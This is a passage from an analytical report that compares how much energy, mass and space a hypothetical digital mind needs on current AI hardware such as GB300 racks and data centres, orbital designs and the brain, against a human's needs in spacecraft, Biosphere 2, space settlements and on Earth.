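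This result holds for computers that operate at Landauer's limit, where a colder machine can erase more bits per joule. Drexler's processors and today's chips use far more energy per operation than the limit requires. If the energy per operation does not depend on temperature, every shell can reuse nearly all of the star's output before passing it on as heat. Wright calculates that five shells, at 1,000, 300, 100, 30 and 10 K, could do work equal to 3.56 times the star's output, about four times as much as the innermost shell alone. But a shell's area is inversely proportional to the fourth power of its temperature, so the outermost would need 100 million times the area of the innermost.

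## Measurements of today's machines and of the brain

Data centres house AI computers in racks, tall steel cabinets that hold the chips and their power supplies, cables and coolant. A chip's specification leaves out most of that equipment, so a rack is a better starting point for measuring mass. One of the main AI racks of 2025 and 2026 is the GB300 NVL72, which NVIDIA designed and several companies sell. It contains 36 ordinary processors and 72 B300 graphics processors (GPUs), which do nearly all the arithmetic.

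The computer maker Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) lists the mass of its version as about 1,500 kilograms, including the coolant. The rack is 2.5 metres high, 0.6 metres wide and 1.07 metres deep, a volume of 1.6 cubic metres. It draws 132 kilowatts in normal use and about 155 at peak. It is slightly less dense than water, so figures per kilogram and per litre are nearly the same.

The processor trays make up about a third of the rack's mass. Lenovo, which also sells the rack, lists the 18 processor trays at 29 kilograms each, the nine switch trays at 17 kilograms each and the frame at 185 kilograms. If HPE's parts weigh about the same, the remaining 600 kilograms or so are power supplies, copper, cables, pipes and coolant.

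### Operations per kilogram

The rack's speed depends on how many bits each number has. For 4-bit numbers, NVIDIA gives a peak of 1.44 × 10^18 operations per second with sparsity and 1.08 × 10^18 without it. Sparsity is a shortcut in which the chip skips some multiplications by zero. The higher figure counts these skipped multiplications as if the chip had performed them, so this report uses the lower, "dense" figure.

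Published figures for 8-bit numbers conflict. NVIDIA gives 7.2 × 10^17 without sparsity, but Lenovo's per-chip figure implies half that, and Tom's Hardware also reports 3.6 × 10^17. The table uses the lower value. Its 16-bit and 32-bit rows come from Lenovo's per-chip figures, halved where they include sparsity.

| Number format | Operations per second | Per kilogram | Per cubic metre | Per watt | One reference mind's share |
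|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 1.08 × 10^18 | 7.2 × 10^14 | 6.8 × 10^17 | 8.2 × 10^12 | 1.4 kg, 1.5 litres, 120 W |
| 8-bit | 3.6 × 10^17 | 2.4 × 10^14 | 2.3 × 10^17 | 2.7 × 10^12 | 4.2 kg, 4.4 litres, 370 W |
| 16-bit | 1.8 × 10^17 | 1.2 × 10^14 | 1.1 × 10^17 | 1.4 × 10^12 | 8.3 kg, 8.9 litres, 730 W |
| 32-bit | 5.8 × 10^15 | 3.8 × 10^12 | 3.6 × 10^15 | 4.4 × 10^10 | 260 kg, 280 litres, 23 kW |

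With 4-bit numbers, the reference mind would occupy 1/1,080 of the rack, a portion that weighs about as much as a human brain. With 32-bit numbers, it would need nearly a fifth of the rack. Companies often run language models on 4-bit or 8-bit numbers, while scientists usually simulate neurons with 32-bit or 64-bit numbers. Nobody knows what precision a digital mind would need. The efficiency in the 16-bit row is close to the 10^12 operations per joule that Sharma took as a fair figure for AI hardware in use.

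These are also peak speeds. Large training runs often reach a third to a half of the peak, because chips spend time waiting for data. At 40 per cent of peak, the 4-bit share rises from 1.4 to 3.5 kilograms and the 16-bit share from 8.3 to 21.

None of this is evidence that a GB300 rack hosts one mind, let alone 1,080. The specification gives only a rate of arithmetic, which the rack can also reach when running a weather forecast. Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 operations per second assumes the right software, and nobody has shown that any existing program qualifies.

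### Memory may run out before speed

NVIDIA lists the rack as having 20 terabytes of GPU memory. Divided among 1,080 reference minds, that is about 19 gigabytes each, enough for a language model with 37 billion 4-bit parameters. A mind that had to keep more data than that in GPU memory would take up a larger share of the rack, even if it did very little arithmetic.

An emulation of a human brain would probably need far more. The brain has on the order of 10^14 synapses, so storing one byte for each takes 100 terabytes. That equals the GPU memory of five racks, which together weigh 7.5 tonnes, more than 5,000 times the 1.4 kilograms in the table's first row.

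The chips must also read their memory fast enough. The GPUs in one rack can read up to 576 terabytes per second, enough to read all their memory about 29 times a second. If an emulation had to read every synapse once a millisecond, it would need about 170 racks, or 260 tonnes, to keep up with a living brain. A better program would read a synapse only when the neuron feeding it fires, perhaps once a second on average. Five racks could then read fast enough, and the number of racks needed would again depend on storage.

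Memories that a mind seldom uses need much less hardware. HPE offers 15-terabyte solid-state drives for the rack, and 84 of them would hold 10^16 bits, the illustrative figure used earlier for a mind's memory. The drives would weigh a few tens of kilograms at most, but retrieving data from them would take much longer.

### From the rack to the power station

A computing rack needs other equipment to run. HPE's cooling unit, which passes heat from the racks' coolant to the building's water, handles 1.3 megawatts and serves at most eight racks. Eight racks at their peak produce 1.24 megawatts, nearly all of the unit's capacity. Other racks hold storage, networking and control equipment. In GIGABYTE's *AI DLC POD NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, a package built around the successor to the GB300, eight computing racks come with 12 management racks.

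Beyond the racks there are outdoor coolers, transformers, batteries and backup generators, and then the building and the power station. Makers publish the mass of a rack, but few operators publish the mass of a whole data centre. The table below therefore combines HPE's figure with round assumptions:

- Management racks weigh a tonne each, and there are 1.5 of them for each computing rack.
- Every watt that reaches the rack takes 1.3 watts from the grid, which is within Sharma's range. The rack then needs 172 kilowatts in total.
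- Cooling and electrical equipment weighs 30 kilograms per kilowatt.
- The building weighs a tonne for each square metre of floor.
- A gas-fired power station weighs 130 kilograms per kilowatt, most of it concrete.

The floor area estimate is based on plans for a data centre campus in Abilene, Texas. The developer Crusoe announced in March 2025 that the campus would have eight buildings, with about 370,000 square metres of floor and 1.2 gigawatts of power. That is 3.2 kilowatts per square metre, so a GB300 rack with its overheads would need 53 square metres.

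| What is counted | Mass per GB300 rack | Per reference mind, 4-bit | Per reference mind, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rack alone | 1.5 tonnes | 1.4 kg | 8.3 kg |
| With management racks | 3.0 tonnes | 2.8 kg | 17 kg |
| With cooling and electrical equipment | 8.2 tonnes | 7.6 kg | 45 kg |
| With the building | 61 tonnes | 57 kg | 340 kg |
| With a gas-fired power station | 84 tonnes | 78 kg | 470 kg |

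Only the first row comes from a specification, and any of the assumptions could be off by a factor of two. Even so, widening the boundary of what is counted multiplies the mass by about 50. With 4-bit numbers, this takes a reference mind from the mass of a brain to roughly the mass of a person.

Most of the increase is concrete. Concrete is cheap and plentiful, and the building outlasts the computers inside it. In a total measured in kilograms, concrete counts the same as the copper and silicon in the rack.

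Including the buildings increases volume even more than mass. If the Abilene buildings average ten metres in height, each rack takes up 530 cubic metres of building, more than 300 times its own volume. A reference mind's share is about half a cubic metre with 4-bit numbers and three cubic metres with 16-bit ones. The whole site covers roughly four square kilometres, or 580 square metres per rack, so each reference mind's share of the land is 0.5 square metres with 4-bit numbers and 3.2 with 16-bit ones.

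The land figure also depends on the type of power station. Suppose a solar farm in a sunny place averages a quarter of its peak output and needs two hectares per megawatt of peak. Supplying one rack would then take 1.4 hectares, or 13 square metres per reference mind with 4-bit numbers and 77 with 16-bit numbers, not counting batteries for the night. A gas-fired station uses much less land, but at 50 per cent efficiency it would burn about 217 tonnes of gas a year to supply one rack, 2.6 times the mass of everything in the table.

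### Data centres in orbit

Engineers who design data centres for orbit have to account for every kilogram because they pay to launch it. Their designs include a complete power supply and cooling system, so their mass totals cover more than the computers, and it is clear what those totals include.

*Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026) estimates a total spacecraft mass of about 34 to 59 kilograms for each kilowatt delivered to the computers. This includes the solar panels, radiators, structure, propulsion, communications, electronics, computer packaging and a margin for shielding. On hardware as efficient as the GB300, a reference mind would need 4 to 7 kilograms of spacecraft with 4-bit numbers and 25 to 43 kilograms with 16-bit numbers.

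The orbital mass per kilowatt is about a tenth of the mass on the ground, or less, when the ground figure includes the building and power station. A spacecraft needs no concrete and can stay in sunlight almost all the time. The GB300 rack alone weighs 11 kilograms per kilowatt, a third of the lowest orbital total, so designers would want lighter packaging for the same chips.

The orbital figure leaves out the rocket. A Falcon 9 weighs about 24 times its maximum payload at lift-off, and nearly all of that is propellant. At that ratio, launching the equivalent of one GB300 rack would take 110 to 190 tonnes of rocket and propellant, comparable to the mass of gas a ground-based rack would use in a year.

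Turyshev also explains that the mass matters so much because it determines how much can be spent on each kilogram. At 40 kilograms per kilowatt, a spacecraft must cost no more than about $250 per kilogram to build and launch if it is to compete with infrastructure on the ground that costs $10,000 per kilowatt. Each extra $1,000 per kilowatt for communications or operations lowers that limit by $25 per kilogram. He concludes that orbital data centres are technically feasible but won't automatically be competitive.

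A megawatt of computing in orbit needs thousands of square metres of solar panel and radiator. Sunlight near the Earth carries about 1,360 watts per square metre, so panels that turn a quarter of it into electricity produce 340 watts per square metre, or a megawatt from 2,900 square metres. Combining the solar cells and radiator in the same panel can save mass. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) describes a 16-megawatt satellite made of thousands of such panels, each between one and four square metres. The chips sit between a solar layer and a radiator, so the design needs no pumps and no separate frame for the solar cells.

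A thin black sheet that faces the Sun and radiates from both sides settles at about 331 K, or 58 °C, where each square metre gives off the 1,360 watts it absorbs. Using some of that energy to run a chip does not change the total heat the sheet must radiate. Silicon works at that temperature, so a flat computer can cool itself at any size, unlike a solid sphere, which overheats as it grows.

Bargatin, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers*, propose hanging computers and solar panels along a tether to supply 2 to 20 megawatts of computing. Passive forces would keep the structure pointing the right way. They also model how the tether would move after a micrometeoroid hit it.

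Computers in orbit wear out or become obsolete long before solar panels need replacing. In the worked examples in *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026), each megawatt is divided into 200 cartridges of 5 kilowatts, and operators replace the computers about every four years, with a range of three to five. If the replacements weighed as much per kilowatt as a GB300 rack, operators would have to launch nearly 3 kilograms per kilowatt each year. The mass in use at any moment would stay the same, so the kilogram-years would not rise, but making and launching the replacements would take more energy.

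### The brain

An average adult human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and uses about 20 watts. Its volume is usually given as about 1.2 litres, but brain tissue is only slightly denser than water, so 1.4 kilograms would fill about 1.35 litres. Healthy brains vary in mass by several hundred grams.

Physiologists work out the brain's power use from the oxygen it takes from the blood. A typical brain takes up about 50 millilitres a minute. Burning glucose with that much oxygen releases about 1,050 joules a minute, or 17 watts, which people often round up to 20.

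Nobody has measured the brain's operations per second in this way, and there is no agreed definition of an operation in a brain. The last three columns below are Carlsmith's estimates divided by the measured quantities, so they include all the uncertainty in his estimates.

| | Power per kilogram | Power per litre | Operations per second per kilogram | Per cubic metre | Per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
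| Brain, at 10^13 operations per second | 14 W | 17 W | 7 × 10^12 | 8 × 10^15 | 5 × 10^11 |
| Brain, at 10^15 | 14 W | 17 W | 7 × 10^14 | 8 × 10^17 | 5 × 10^13 |
| Brain, at 10^17 | 14 W | 17 W | 7 × 10^16 | 8 × 10^19 | 5 × 10^15 |
| GB300 rack, 4-bit | 88 W | 83 W | 7 × 10^14 | 7 × 10^17 | 8 × 10^12 |
| GB300 rack, 16-bit | 88 W | 83 W | 1 × 10^14 | 1 × 10^17 | 1 × 10^12 |

The first two columns give the firmest comparison. A GB300 rack's power density, in watts per kilogram, is about six times the brain's. If the two did equal work per kilogram, the rack would use about six times as much energy for the same work.

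If the brain performs 10^15 operations per second, it and the 4-bit rack do the same amount of computation per kilogram, but this is a coincidence of the figure chosen for the reference mind. At the bottom of Carlsmith's range, the rack would do 100 times as much per kilogram as the brain, and at the top it would do a hundredth as much.

People know how fast a rack computes but can only infer how much a human brain computes. They also have no evidence that a rack has a mind, whereas they know that a human brain has one. The brain's 1.4 kilograms exclude the body, so that figure should be compared with the machine's mass within its narrowest boundary.

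### How fast the hardware is improving

The successor to the GB300 is NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72. GIGABYTE's version is a rack of 1.66 cubic metres, almost the same size as the GB300 rack. NVIDIA's datasheet of June 2026, whose figures are preliminary, gives the rack a dense speed of 2.52 × 10^18 operations per second for 4-bit numbers, 2.3 times the GB300's. Its speed is 3.5 times the GB300's for 8-bit numbers and 1.6 times for 16-bit numbers.

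NVIDIA's figures for a whole 100-megawatt data centre are 40,000 of the new chips and 1.4 × 10^21 operations per second with 4-bit numbers. That works out to 71 watts per reference mind, or 625 watts with 16-bit numbers.

The same pattern appears over a longer period. The table gives each chip's dense peak speed divided by its rated power. Rubin's 1,800 watts comes from one of the smaller systems in NVIDIA's datasheet, and other versions may use more.

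| Chip | Year | 16-bit operations per joule | Operations per joule in the chip's smallest floating-point format |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 7.8 × 10^11 | 7.8 × 10^11 (16-bit) |
| H100 | 2022 | 1.4 × 10^12 | 2.8 × 10^12 (8-bit) |
| B300 | 2025 | 1.8 × 10^12 | 1.1 × 10^13 (4-bit) |
| Rubin | 2026 | 2.2 × 10^12 | 1.9 × 10^13 (4-bit) |

Operations per joule rose 25-fold in six years when each chip used its smallest number format, but less than threefold for 16-bit numbers. Most of the 25-fold gain therefore came from using shorter numbers. Chip makers can't keep shortening them for long, because two more halvings would take them from four bits to one.

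Speed per unit of chip area has grown faster than efficiency. The A100 has an area of 826 square millimetres and the B300 about 1,600, spread over two pieces of silicon. From the A100 to the B300, speed per square millimetre for 16-bit numbers rose about fourfold. Power per unit of area nearly doubled, to almost 90 watts per square centimetre, so some of the saving in silicon required more cooling.

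In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023), Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated how energy-efficient conventional silicon chips could become. They added up the energy lost in switching transistors, in charging the wires between them and in leakage. Their central estimate for the limit was 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule, about 200 times their figure for chips at the time.

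According to its specification, Rubin is still about 240 times below that limit. The gap should have narrowed since 2023, so Ho and his co-authors must have used more generous figures for that year's chips than NVIDIA's dense ones. At the last six years' rate of 16-bit improvement, about 19 per cent a year, closing the gap would take some 30 years.

A chip at their limit would run the reference mind on 0.2 watts. That is still about 74,000 times Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit per operation at room temperature. If racks kept the GB300's mass per watt, the mind's share would fall from 1.4 kilograms to about 2.4 grams.

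GPU memory capacity has not grown as quickly. The Vera Rubin rack has 20.7 terabytes, compared with the GB300's 20, although its GPUs can read that memory nearly three times as fast. The slower memory attached to its ordinary processors has roughly tripled. The brain emulation that needed the GPU memory of five GB300 racks would need nearly five Vera Rubin racks.

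## How much matter and space people need

An AI rack and the power station that supplies it together have about 50 times the mass of the rack alone. For a person, including the much larger system needed to supply air, water and food can multiply the mass by thousands. The size of that system depends on how much the Earth's natural processes contribute, and on whether the aim is to keep people alive or to let them live well.

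### The body and what passes through it

An adult weighs about 70 kilograms, takes up about 70 litres and gives off about 100 watts of heat. A NASA standard for planning astronauts' meals gives an average of 82.9 kilograms and 12,724 kilojoules a day (147 watts) for men, and 65.1 kilograms and 9,807 kilojoules a day (114 watts) for women. At 100 watts, a 70-kilogram body uses 1.4 watts per kilogram, a tenth of the brain's power density.

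Matter also flows through the body. A person takes in roughly 0.8 kilograms of oxygen, 0.6 kilograms of dry food and three kilograms of water a day, or about 1.6 tonnes a year. Recycling can supply the same atoms repeatedly, but they can't be used while they are being recycled. The mass tied up is the daily intake multiplied by the number of days recycling takes. If a machine cleans water in two days, a supply of three kilograms a day ties up only six kilograms. Food takes longer to replace. If a crop needs four months to grow, enough plants to yield about 70 kilograms of dry food must always be growing, and their stems, roots and soil tie up additional mass.

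### The smallest acceptable cabin

A spacecraft crew needs room to work, wash and sleep as well as supplies. NASA's *Minimum Acceptable Net Habitable Volume for Long-Duration Exploration Missions* sets the minimum at 25 cubic metres per person for a crew of six on a 30-month trip to Mars. Net habitable volume is the space left for the crew after subtracting equipment, stores, rubbish and unusable corners. Five outside experts, in fields including psychology, architecture and ergonomics, agreed on the figure in January 2014.

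The panel listed the crew's tasks and took the minimum volume for each from earlier NASA work. It then grouped the tasks that could share a space, such as exercise and medical care, into seven areas. Each person gets private quarters of 5.4 cubic metres, compared with 2.1 on the International Space Station. The total is for weightless conditions, in which people can use the walls and ceiling, and it excludes most stored supplies. A smaller crew might need more room per person, because a dining area or a bathroom doesn't shrink in proportion to the number of people using it. In a building with ceilings 2.5 metres high, 25 cubic metres would be ten square metres of floor.

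The figure of 25 cubic metres is an expert judgement. Nobody had tested whether that is enough and 20 is too few, and the panel calls for experiments to check. Earlier stations had more room, from 33.5 cubic metres per person on the Soviet Salyut to 120 on Skylab, though those totals may include some equipment space that the panel's figure leaves out. The longest mission in the comparison lasted 438 days, less than half the length of the planned trip.

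A NASA presentation reports no evident correlation between a mission's length and the minimum cabin volume. The 2014 panel also advised against a smaller cabin for shorter trips, since the crew would still have to do the same things. Participants at a 2011 NASA workshop concluded that nobody yet understood well enough how stress, volume and layout affect one another. *Defining the Required Net Habitable Volume for Long-Duration Exploration Missions* describes a later exercise for a crew of four, which again relied on a list of activities, earlier research and expert opinion.

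### A space station without a farm

The International Space Station has a mass of 419,725 kilograms and a habitable volume of 388 cubic metres, according to NASA. With its usual crew of seven, that is 60 tonnes and 55 cubic metres per person, or 144 cubic metres per person if all the pressurised space is counted. The 2014 panel used 85 cubic metres per person, so it must have counted the volume or the crew differently.

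NASA puts the International Space Station's power at 75 to 90 kilowatts, or 11 to 13 kilowatts for each of seven people. Boeing's *International Space Station* gives 120 kilowatts, or 17 per person, and 215 kilowatts with new solar arrays, which would be 31 per person. Some of this power runs laboratories, so keeping seven people alive takes less.

In another way, these figures are too low. The 60 tonnes per person cover a home and a workplace, but not the farms on Earth that produce nearly all the food resupply ships carry to the station.

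### Closing the loop

Regenerating air takes little matter. In 1961, Moscow researcher Yevgeny Shepelev lived for a day in a sealed chamber where about 30 litres of algae supplied his air and water. *Using a Closed Ecological System to Study Earth's Biosphere* (Nelson, Burgess and colleagues, 1993) recounts that hopes for such simple systems faded when the algae proved unpalatable.

Soviet researchers in Siberia then added crops. Their BIOS-3 habitat held two or three people for up to six months in just over 300 cubic metres, or about 100 cubic metres each for a crew of three. Lettuce, wheat, potatoes and beets grew under lamps with their roots in water. The system regenerated almost all the air and more than 90 per cent of the water, but only about half the food. The crew brought in dried meat and sent most of their waste outside.

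Biosphere 2, a sealed greenhouse in Arizona, was a far larger attempt. Eight people lived in it from September 1991 to September 1993, with a farm, living quarters and small versions of a rainforest, savannah, desert, marsh and ocean. It covered 1.28 hectares and enclosed about 180,000 cubic metres, or 1,600 square metres and about 22,500 cubic metres per person.

*Food Production and Nutrition in Biosphere 2* (Silverstone and Nelson, 1996) lists 16,700 cubic metres of soil and 4,700 of water. If the soil weighed 1.5 tonnes per cubic metre, the soil, water and air weighed about 30,000 tonnes, or 3,700 tonnes per person, excluding glass, steel and concrete. The farm and living quarters alone held about 520 tonnes per person.

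It also used an average of 250 kilowatts of electricity per resident, a hundred times humanity's average energy use per person. The equipment inside drew 800 kilowatts in total, and the support systems outside drew another 1,200. Sunlight added about 210 kilowatts per resident. Much of the machinery moved air and water and carried heat away, as wind, rain and open sky do outdoors.

### Where the oxygen went

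The oxygen in Biosphere 2 fell from 20.9 per cent of the air to about 14.5 per cent in 16 months, and the managers then pumped in more. The crew's breathing accounts for little of the loss. About 12 tonnes of oxygen disappeared, but the crew used only about three, most of which the plants could have replaced. The air had started with about 39 tonnes, enough to last the crew of eight some 16 years even without plants.

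Geochemists later worked out the cause. The builders had put too much organic matter into the soil, and microbes used up oxygen as they broke it down. Plants would normally have turned the resulting carbon dioxide back into oxygen, but bare concrete inside the building absorbed much of it first.

The same fault would have done damage more slowly in a larger volume of air. Biosphere 2 had about 22 tonnes of air per person, while the Earth has more than 600,000. Nelson and colleagues estimate that a molecule of carbon dioxide stayed in Biosphere 2's air for one to four days, compared with about three years in the Earth's atmosphere. The carbon dioxide concentration often changed by 500 to 600 parts per million within a day, which is more than the total concentration in outdoor air. It averaged 1,060 parts per million in June 1992 and 2,466 in December 1991, when the plants had less light.

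Because the habitat held so little air, the crew had to help regulate it. They pruned plants to stimulate fresh growth, watered the desert early, put off making compost and ran a chemical scrubber. Shrinking a habitat therefore saves air and soil but takes more machinery, labour and attention.

### Why eight people went hungry

Silverstone and Nelson report that 2,000 square metres of crops supplied about 80 per cent of the crew's food over the two years. Food grown before the start helped make up the difference. The diet averaged 2,200 kilocalories a day and contained very little meat. Crew members lost 10 to 20 per cent of their body weight, mostly in the first six months, and spent about 45 per cent of their working time farming and preparing food.

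Poor light did the most damage, because the glass and its frame blocked more than half the sunlight and two winters were unusually cloudy. One wheat crop that received three times as much light as another yielded six times as much grain. Mites, worms and fungi also attacked the crops, and the crew couldn't use toxic pesticides in such a small volume of air.

The farm produced 1,823 kilocalories per person per day, using 250 square metres per person. At that yield, NASA's diet for the average female astronaut would need about 320 square metres, and its diet for the average male astronaut about 420. Better light would reduce both areas.

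Later trials did better. A second crew of seven, who entered Biosphere 2 in 1994, grew all their own food but stayed only six months. In Beijing, two teams of four took turns living in Lunar Palace 1 for a total of 370 days in 2017 and 2018. Its organisers reported recycling 98 per cent of the materials. The facility had about 160 square metres of floor and 500 cubic metres of space, or about 40 square metres and 125 cubic metres for each member of a team.

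Lunar Palace 1 saved space by growing plants in stacked layers under electric lamps, but generating electricity for the lamps also takes space. If 3 per cent of the lamps' light energy ends up in food, and the lamps turn half their electricity into light, a 120-watt diet takes eight kilowatts of electricity. The solar farm assumed earlier for data centres, averaging 12.5 watts per square metre, would need 640 square metres to supply it, twice the crop area a person would need in Biosphere 2. A nuclear reactor would take up much less land, so indoor farming saves space only when the electricity comes from a compact source.

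### Settlements in space

In 1975 a summer study run by NASA and Stanford University designed a permanent home in space for 10,000 people, now known as the Stanford torus. It is a hollow ring 1.8 kilometres across that turns once a minute, so that people on the inside of the outer rim feel roughly normal gravity. The design gives each resident 67 square metres of area, including farmland, and 6,900 cubic metres of volume.

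Its structure weighs 150,000 tonnes (15 per resident), its air 44,000 tonnes (4.4 per resident) and its radiation shield 9.9 million tonnes (990 per resident). The shield makes up 98 per cent of the total, which excludes soil, buildings and other contents.

On Earth, ten tonnes of air above each square metre of ground stop most cosmic rays. The designers calculated that 4.5 tonnes per square metre of hull would be enough, partly because many particles arrive at a slant and so pass through more material. They also considered a magnetic shield of moderate strength, but it would have raised the radiation dose, because the fastest particles would have got through and struck the shield's structure, producing showers of other particles.

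The mass of the shield follows from the area of the floor:

shield per person = floor area per person × hull area per square metre of floor × shield per square metre of hull.

In the torus this is 67 × 3.1 × 4.5, or about 930 tonnes, and a little more because the shield sits slightly outside the hull. Building a larger ring of the same shape would not reduce it. A shape with less hull for its floor would. By this formula, the longest cylinder in the study would need about 330 tonnes of shield per person. (The study's table implies only 28, which doesn't fit its own figures for the hull and is probably a misprint.)

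Stacking floors or moving the farms outside the shield also reduces the mass needed per person. The study describes a smaller sphere with its farms outside the shield and 35 square metres of living area per person instead of 47. It weighs about 340 tonnes per person, not counting the farms.

Globus, Covey and Faber (2017), in *Space Settlement*, propose making settlements much lighter by placing them in a low orbit above the equator and spinning them faster. In that orbit, the Earth and its magnetic field block so much radiation that a settlement might need little or no shielding. They also argue that residents could adapt to four turns a minute. For the same artificial gravity, the radius is inversely proportional to the square of the spin rate, so going from one turn a minute to four shrinks the radius from 895 metres to 56.

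The unshielded settlements modelled by Globus and colleagues weigh between 16 and 19 tonnes per person, with 40 square metres of living space each. With shielding, the same designs weigh 519 and 725 tonnes per person. People need the same protection in both cases, but in low Earth orbit the Earth provides it, so the lower figures don't include its mass. The lightest designs also weigh less than a third as much per person as the International Space Station, which was actually built, so the real figure could well be higher. Globus and colleagues suspect that social and psychological needs will set the minimum size of a settlement once its radius can be this small.

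In *A radically easier path to space settlement*, Globus estimates that a settlement beyond the Earth's magnetic field needs a shield of about seven tonnes of water or eleven tonnes of lunar soil per square metre of hull. With lunar soil, the torus would need about 2,300 tonnes of shield per person, more than twice the 1975 figure. But almost any material would do, including slag, the waste left from smelting ore, and water in the shield could also serve as a reserve for drinking and farming. Most of the settlement's mass can therefore be ordinary material, unlike the copper and refined silicon in a computer.

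### Land on Earth

The Earth has about 149 million square kilometres of land. About 106 million of those are neither ice nor barren ground, which is 1.3 hectares for each of 8.1 billion people. Cropland covers about 16 million square kilometres, or 0.2 hectares (2,000 square metres) per person, and pasture covers roughly twice as much. Towns, roads and other built-up land cover about 130 square metres per person.

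One person's share of the world's cropland is as large as the whole farm in Biosphere 2, which came close to feeding eight people. Its residents harvested three or four crops a year from each plot, did much of the work by hand and ate little meat. The world's cropland also produces animal feed, fuel and cotton. Present land use reflects how people live now, and a determined effort could feed them from much less land.

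Area describes the need for farmland better than mass or volume does because the sunlight and rain a field receives depend on its area. A field's mass depends on how much soil and air is counted. For a field of 2,000 square metres, the top 30 centimetres of soil weigh about 780 tonnes, the top metre weighs about 2,600, and the air above adds another 20,000. What is counted doesn't change how much wheat the field can grow, but doubling the area roughly doubles the harvest.

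The usual figure for energy use, about 2,500 watts per person, covers only fuel and electricity, not the sunlight that falls on cropland. Averaged over day and night, that sunlight comes to roughly 200 watts per square metre, or some 400 kilowatts for each person's share of cropland.

Mass is a better measure of what people have built. Buildings, roads, machines and other manufactured objects weigh about 1.1 trillion tonnes worldwide, or roughly 140 tonnes per person. Most of that weight is concrete, sand, gravel, brick and asphalt. The data centre's weight also comes mostly from ordinary materials.

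### Surviving and living well

NASA's 25 cubic metres are meant to keep a crew healthy enough to complete a mission. Astronauts are volunteers who have passed strict selection, and they expect to go home. Many people would find it intolerable to spend their whole lives in the same amount of space.

European prison standards give a lower limit on the space a person needs. The Council of Europe's committee against torture asks for at least four square metres per prisoner in a shared cell, not counting the toilet. Below three square metres, the European Court of Human Rights presumes conditions are degrading unless other circumstances outweigh the lack of space. A good life needs much more space than this, because these are minimums for punishment and apply to people who should be able to leave the cell for part of the day.

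Long confinement harms some people even when they have more room. According to the NASA presentation, astronauts do well on six-month missions, but people at isolated Antarctic stations have suffered from conditions such as depression, which may have led to some evacuations. In 2010 and 2011, six men spent 520 days in a mock spacecraft in Moscow with a volume of about 550 cubic metres, or more than 90 per man. One of them reported symptoms of depression in most weeks, while two showed no disturbance or distress. Such problems could come from monotony and separation from family rather than lack of space, so we can't tell from these cases how many cubic metres a person needs.

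Evidence from ordinary housing has a similar weakness. Tuberculosis and other infections spread more easily in crowded homes because people share the air. Crowding is also associated with poor sleep, mental distress and worse results at school, but poor families are more likely to live in crowded homes, and poverty may contribute to these problems too. In Hong Kong the median home has only about 16 square metres of floor per person, yet life expectancy is among the highest in the world. People there can leave their flats for streets, parks and hills, which a crew in a sealed cabin can't do.

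A good layout can make up for some lack of space. The 2014 NASA panel asked for private quarters, quiet areas separated from noisy ones, windows, and a table big enough for everyone to eat together. It warned that its minimum might no longer be acceptable if a designer took space from one area to enlarge another.

The designers of the Stanford torus chose a ring over a lighter design because they thought it would be a more pleasant home. Twenty-five pairs of small linked spheres would have housed the same 10,000 people with half the structural mass, saving 7.5 tonnes per person. But the longest view inside would have been 130 metres instead of 640, and the designers thought the cramped interiors and many cables would feel oppressive.

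The table lists the matter and space each person needs, from the narrowest boundary to the widest. A dash means that there is no single agreed figure for that boundary or that the design studies used here do not give one.

| What is counted | Mass per person | Space per person | Power per person | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body | 70 kg | 0.07 m³ | 100 W | Measured |
| Smallest acceptable cabin | — | 25 m³ | — | Expert standard |
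| International Space Station, crew of seven, food from Earth | 60 tonnes | 55 m³ | 11–13 kW | Measured |
| Light settlement in low equatorial orbit | 16–19 tonnes | 40 m² of living space | — | Design |
| Stanford torus | 1,010 tonnes, 98% of it shield | 67 m², 6,900 m³ | — | Design |
| Biosphere 2 | 3,700 tonnes of soil, water and air | 1,600 m², 22,500 m³ | 250 kW of electricity, 210 kW of sunlight | Measured, with mass estimated from volume |
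| Life on Earth today | 140 tonnes of manufactured objects | 2,000 m² of cropland, within 13,000 m² of habitable land | 2.5 kW of fuel and electricity, 400 kW of sunlight on cropland | World averages |

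## Energy, mass and volume compared: when the ranking changes

A person needs between 70 kilograms and thousands of tonnes of matter, depending on whether the count includes only the body or also a sealed habitat. A reference mind with 4-bit numbers needs 1.4 kilograms of a GB300 rack, or 78 kilograms with its share of the building and power station. Comparing one person with one machine gives separate advantage ratios for energy, mass and volume. A ratio of 1 means both need the same amount, and the ratios can be above 1 for one resource and below 1 for another.

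### Power density links energy to mass

Power density is the power a mind uses for each kilogram inside its accounting boundary, so dividing the power by the power density gives the mass. Doing this for both the person and the digital mind gives

mass ratio = energy ratio × (digital power density / human power density).

A digital mind that needs only 1/N as much energy as a person can still need more mass, but only if its hardware uses less than 1/N as much power per kilogram as the person does.

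In Shulman and Bostrom's illustration, a person uses 120 times as much energy as a digital mind. A human body uses 1.4 watts per kilogram, so the person would need less mass than the digital mind only if the hardware drew less than 0.012 watts per kilogram. A GB300 rack draws 88 watts per kilogram, about 62 times as much as a body. With hardware like that, the person would need about 7,400 times as much mass as the digital mind.

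The rule works for fast and slow minds alike if both sides are counted per subjective year, because a year's energy divided by the power density gives kilogram-years. For volume, watts per cubic metre take the place of watts per kilogram:

volume ratio = energy ratio × (digital watts per cubic metre / human watts per cubic metre).

A human body and a rack both have roughly the density of water, so the ratio of body to rack is nearly the same by mass as by volume. A room full of air is much less dense than a rack, so counting the room as part of what a person needs raises the volume ratio far more than the mass ratio.

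### Today's hardware

A human body gives off 100 watts, and the reference mind's share of a GB300 rack draws about 122 watts with 4-bit numbers. The human-to-machine ratio is 0.8 for energy and 50 for mass, so the person needs slightly less power and the machine needs much less matter. With 16-bit numbers the ratios are 0.14 and 8, so the person still needs less energy and the machine less matter. With 32-bit numbers they are 0.004 and 0.27, so the person needs less of both.

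These figures use peak speeds. If the rack reached only 40 per cent of its peak on the same power, the 4-bit ratios would fall to 0.33 and 20.

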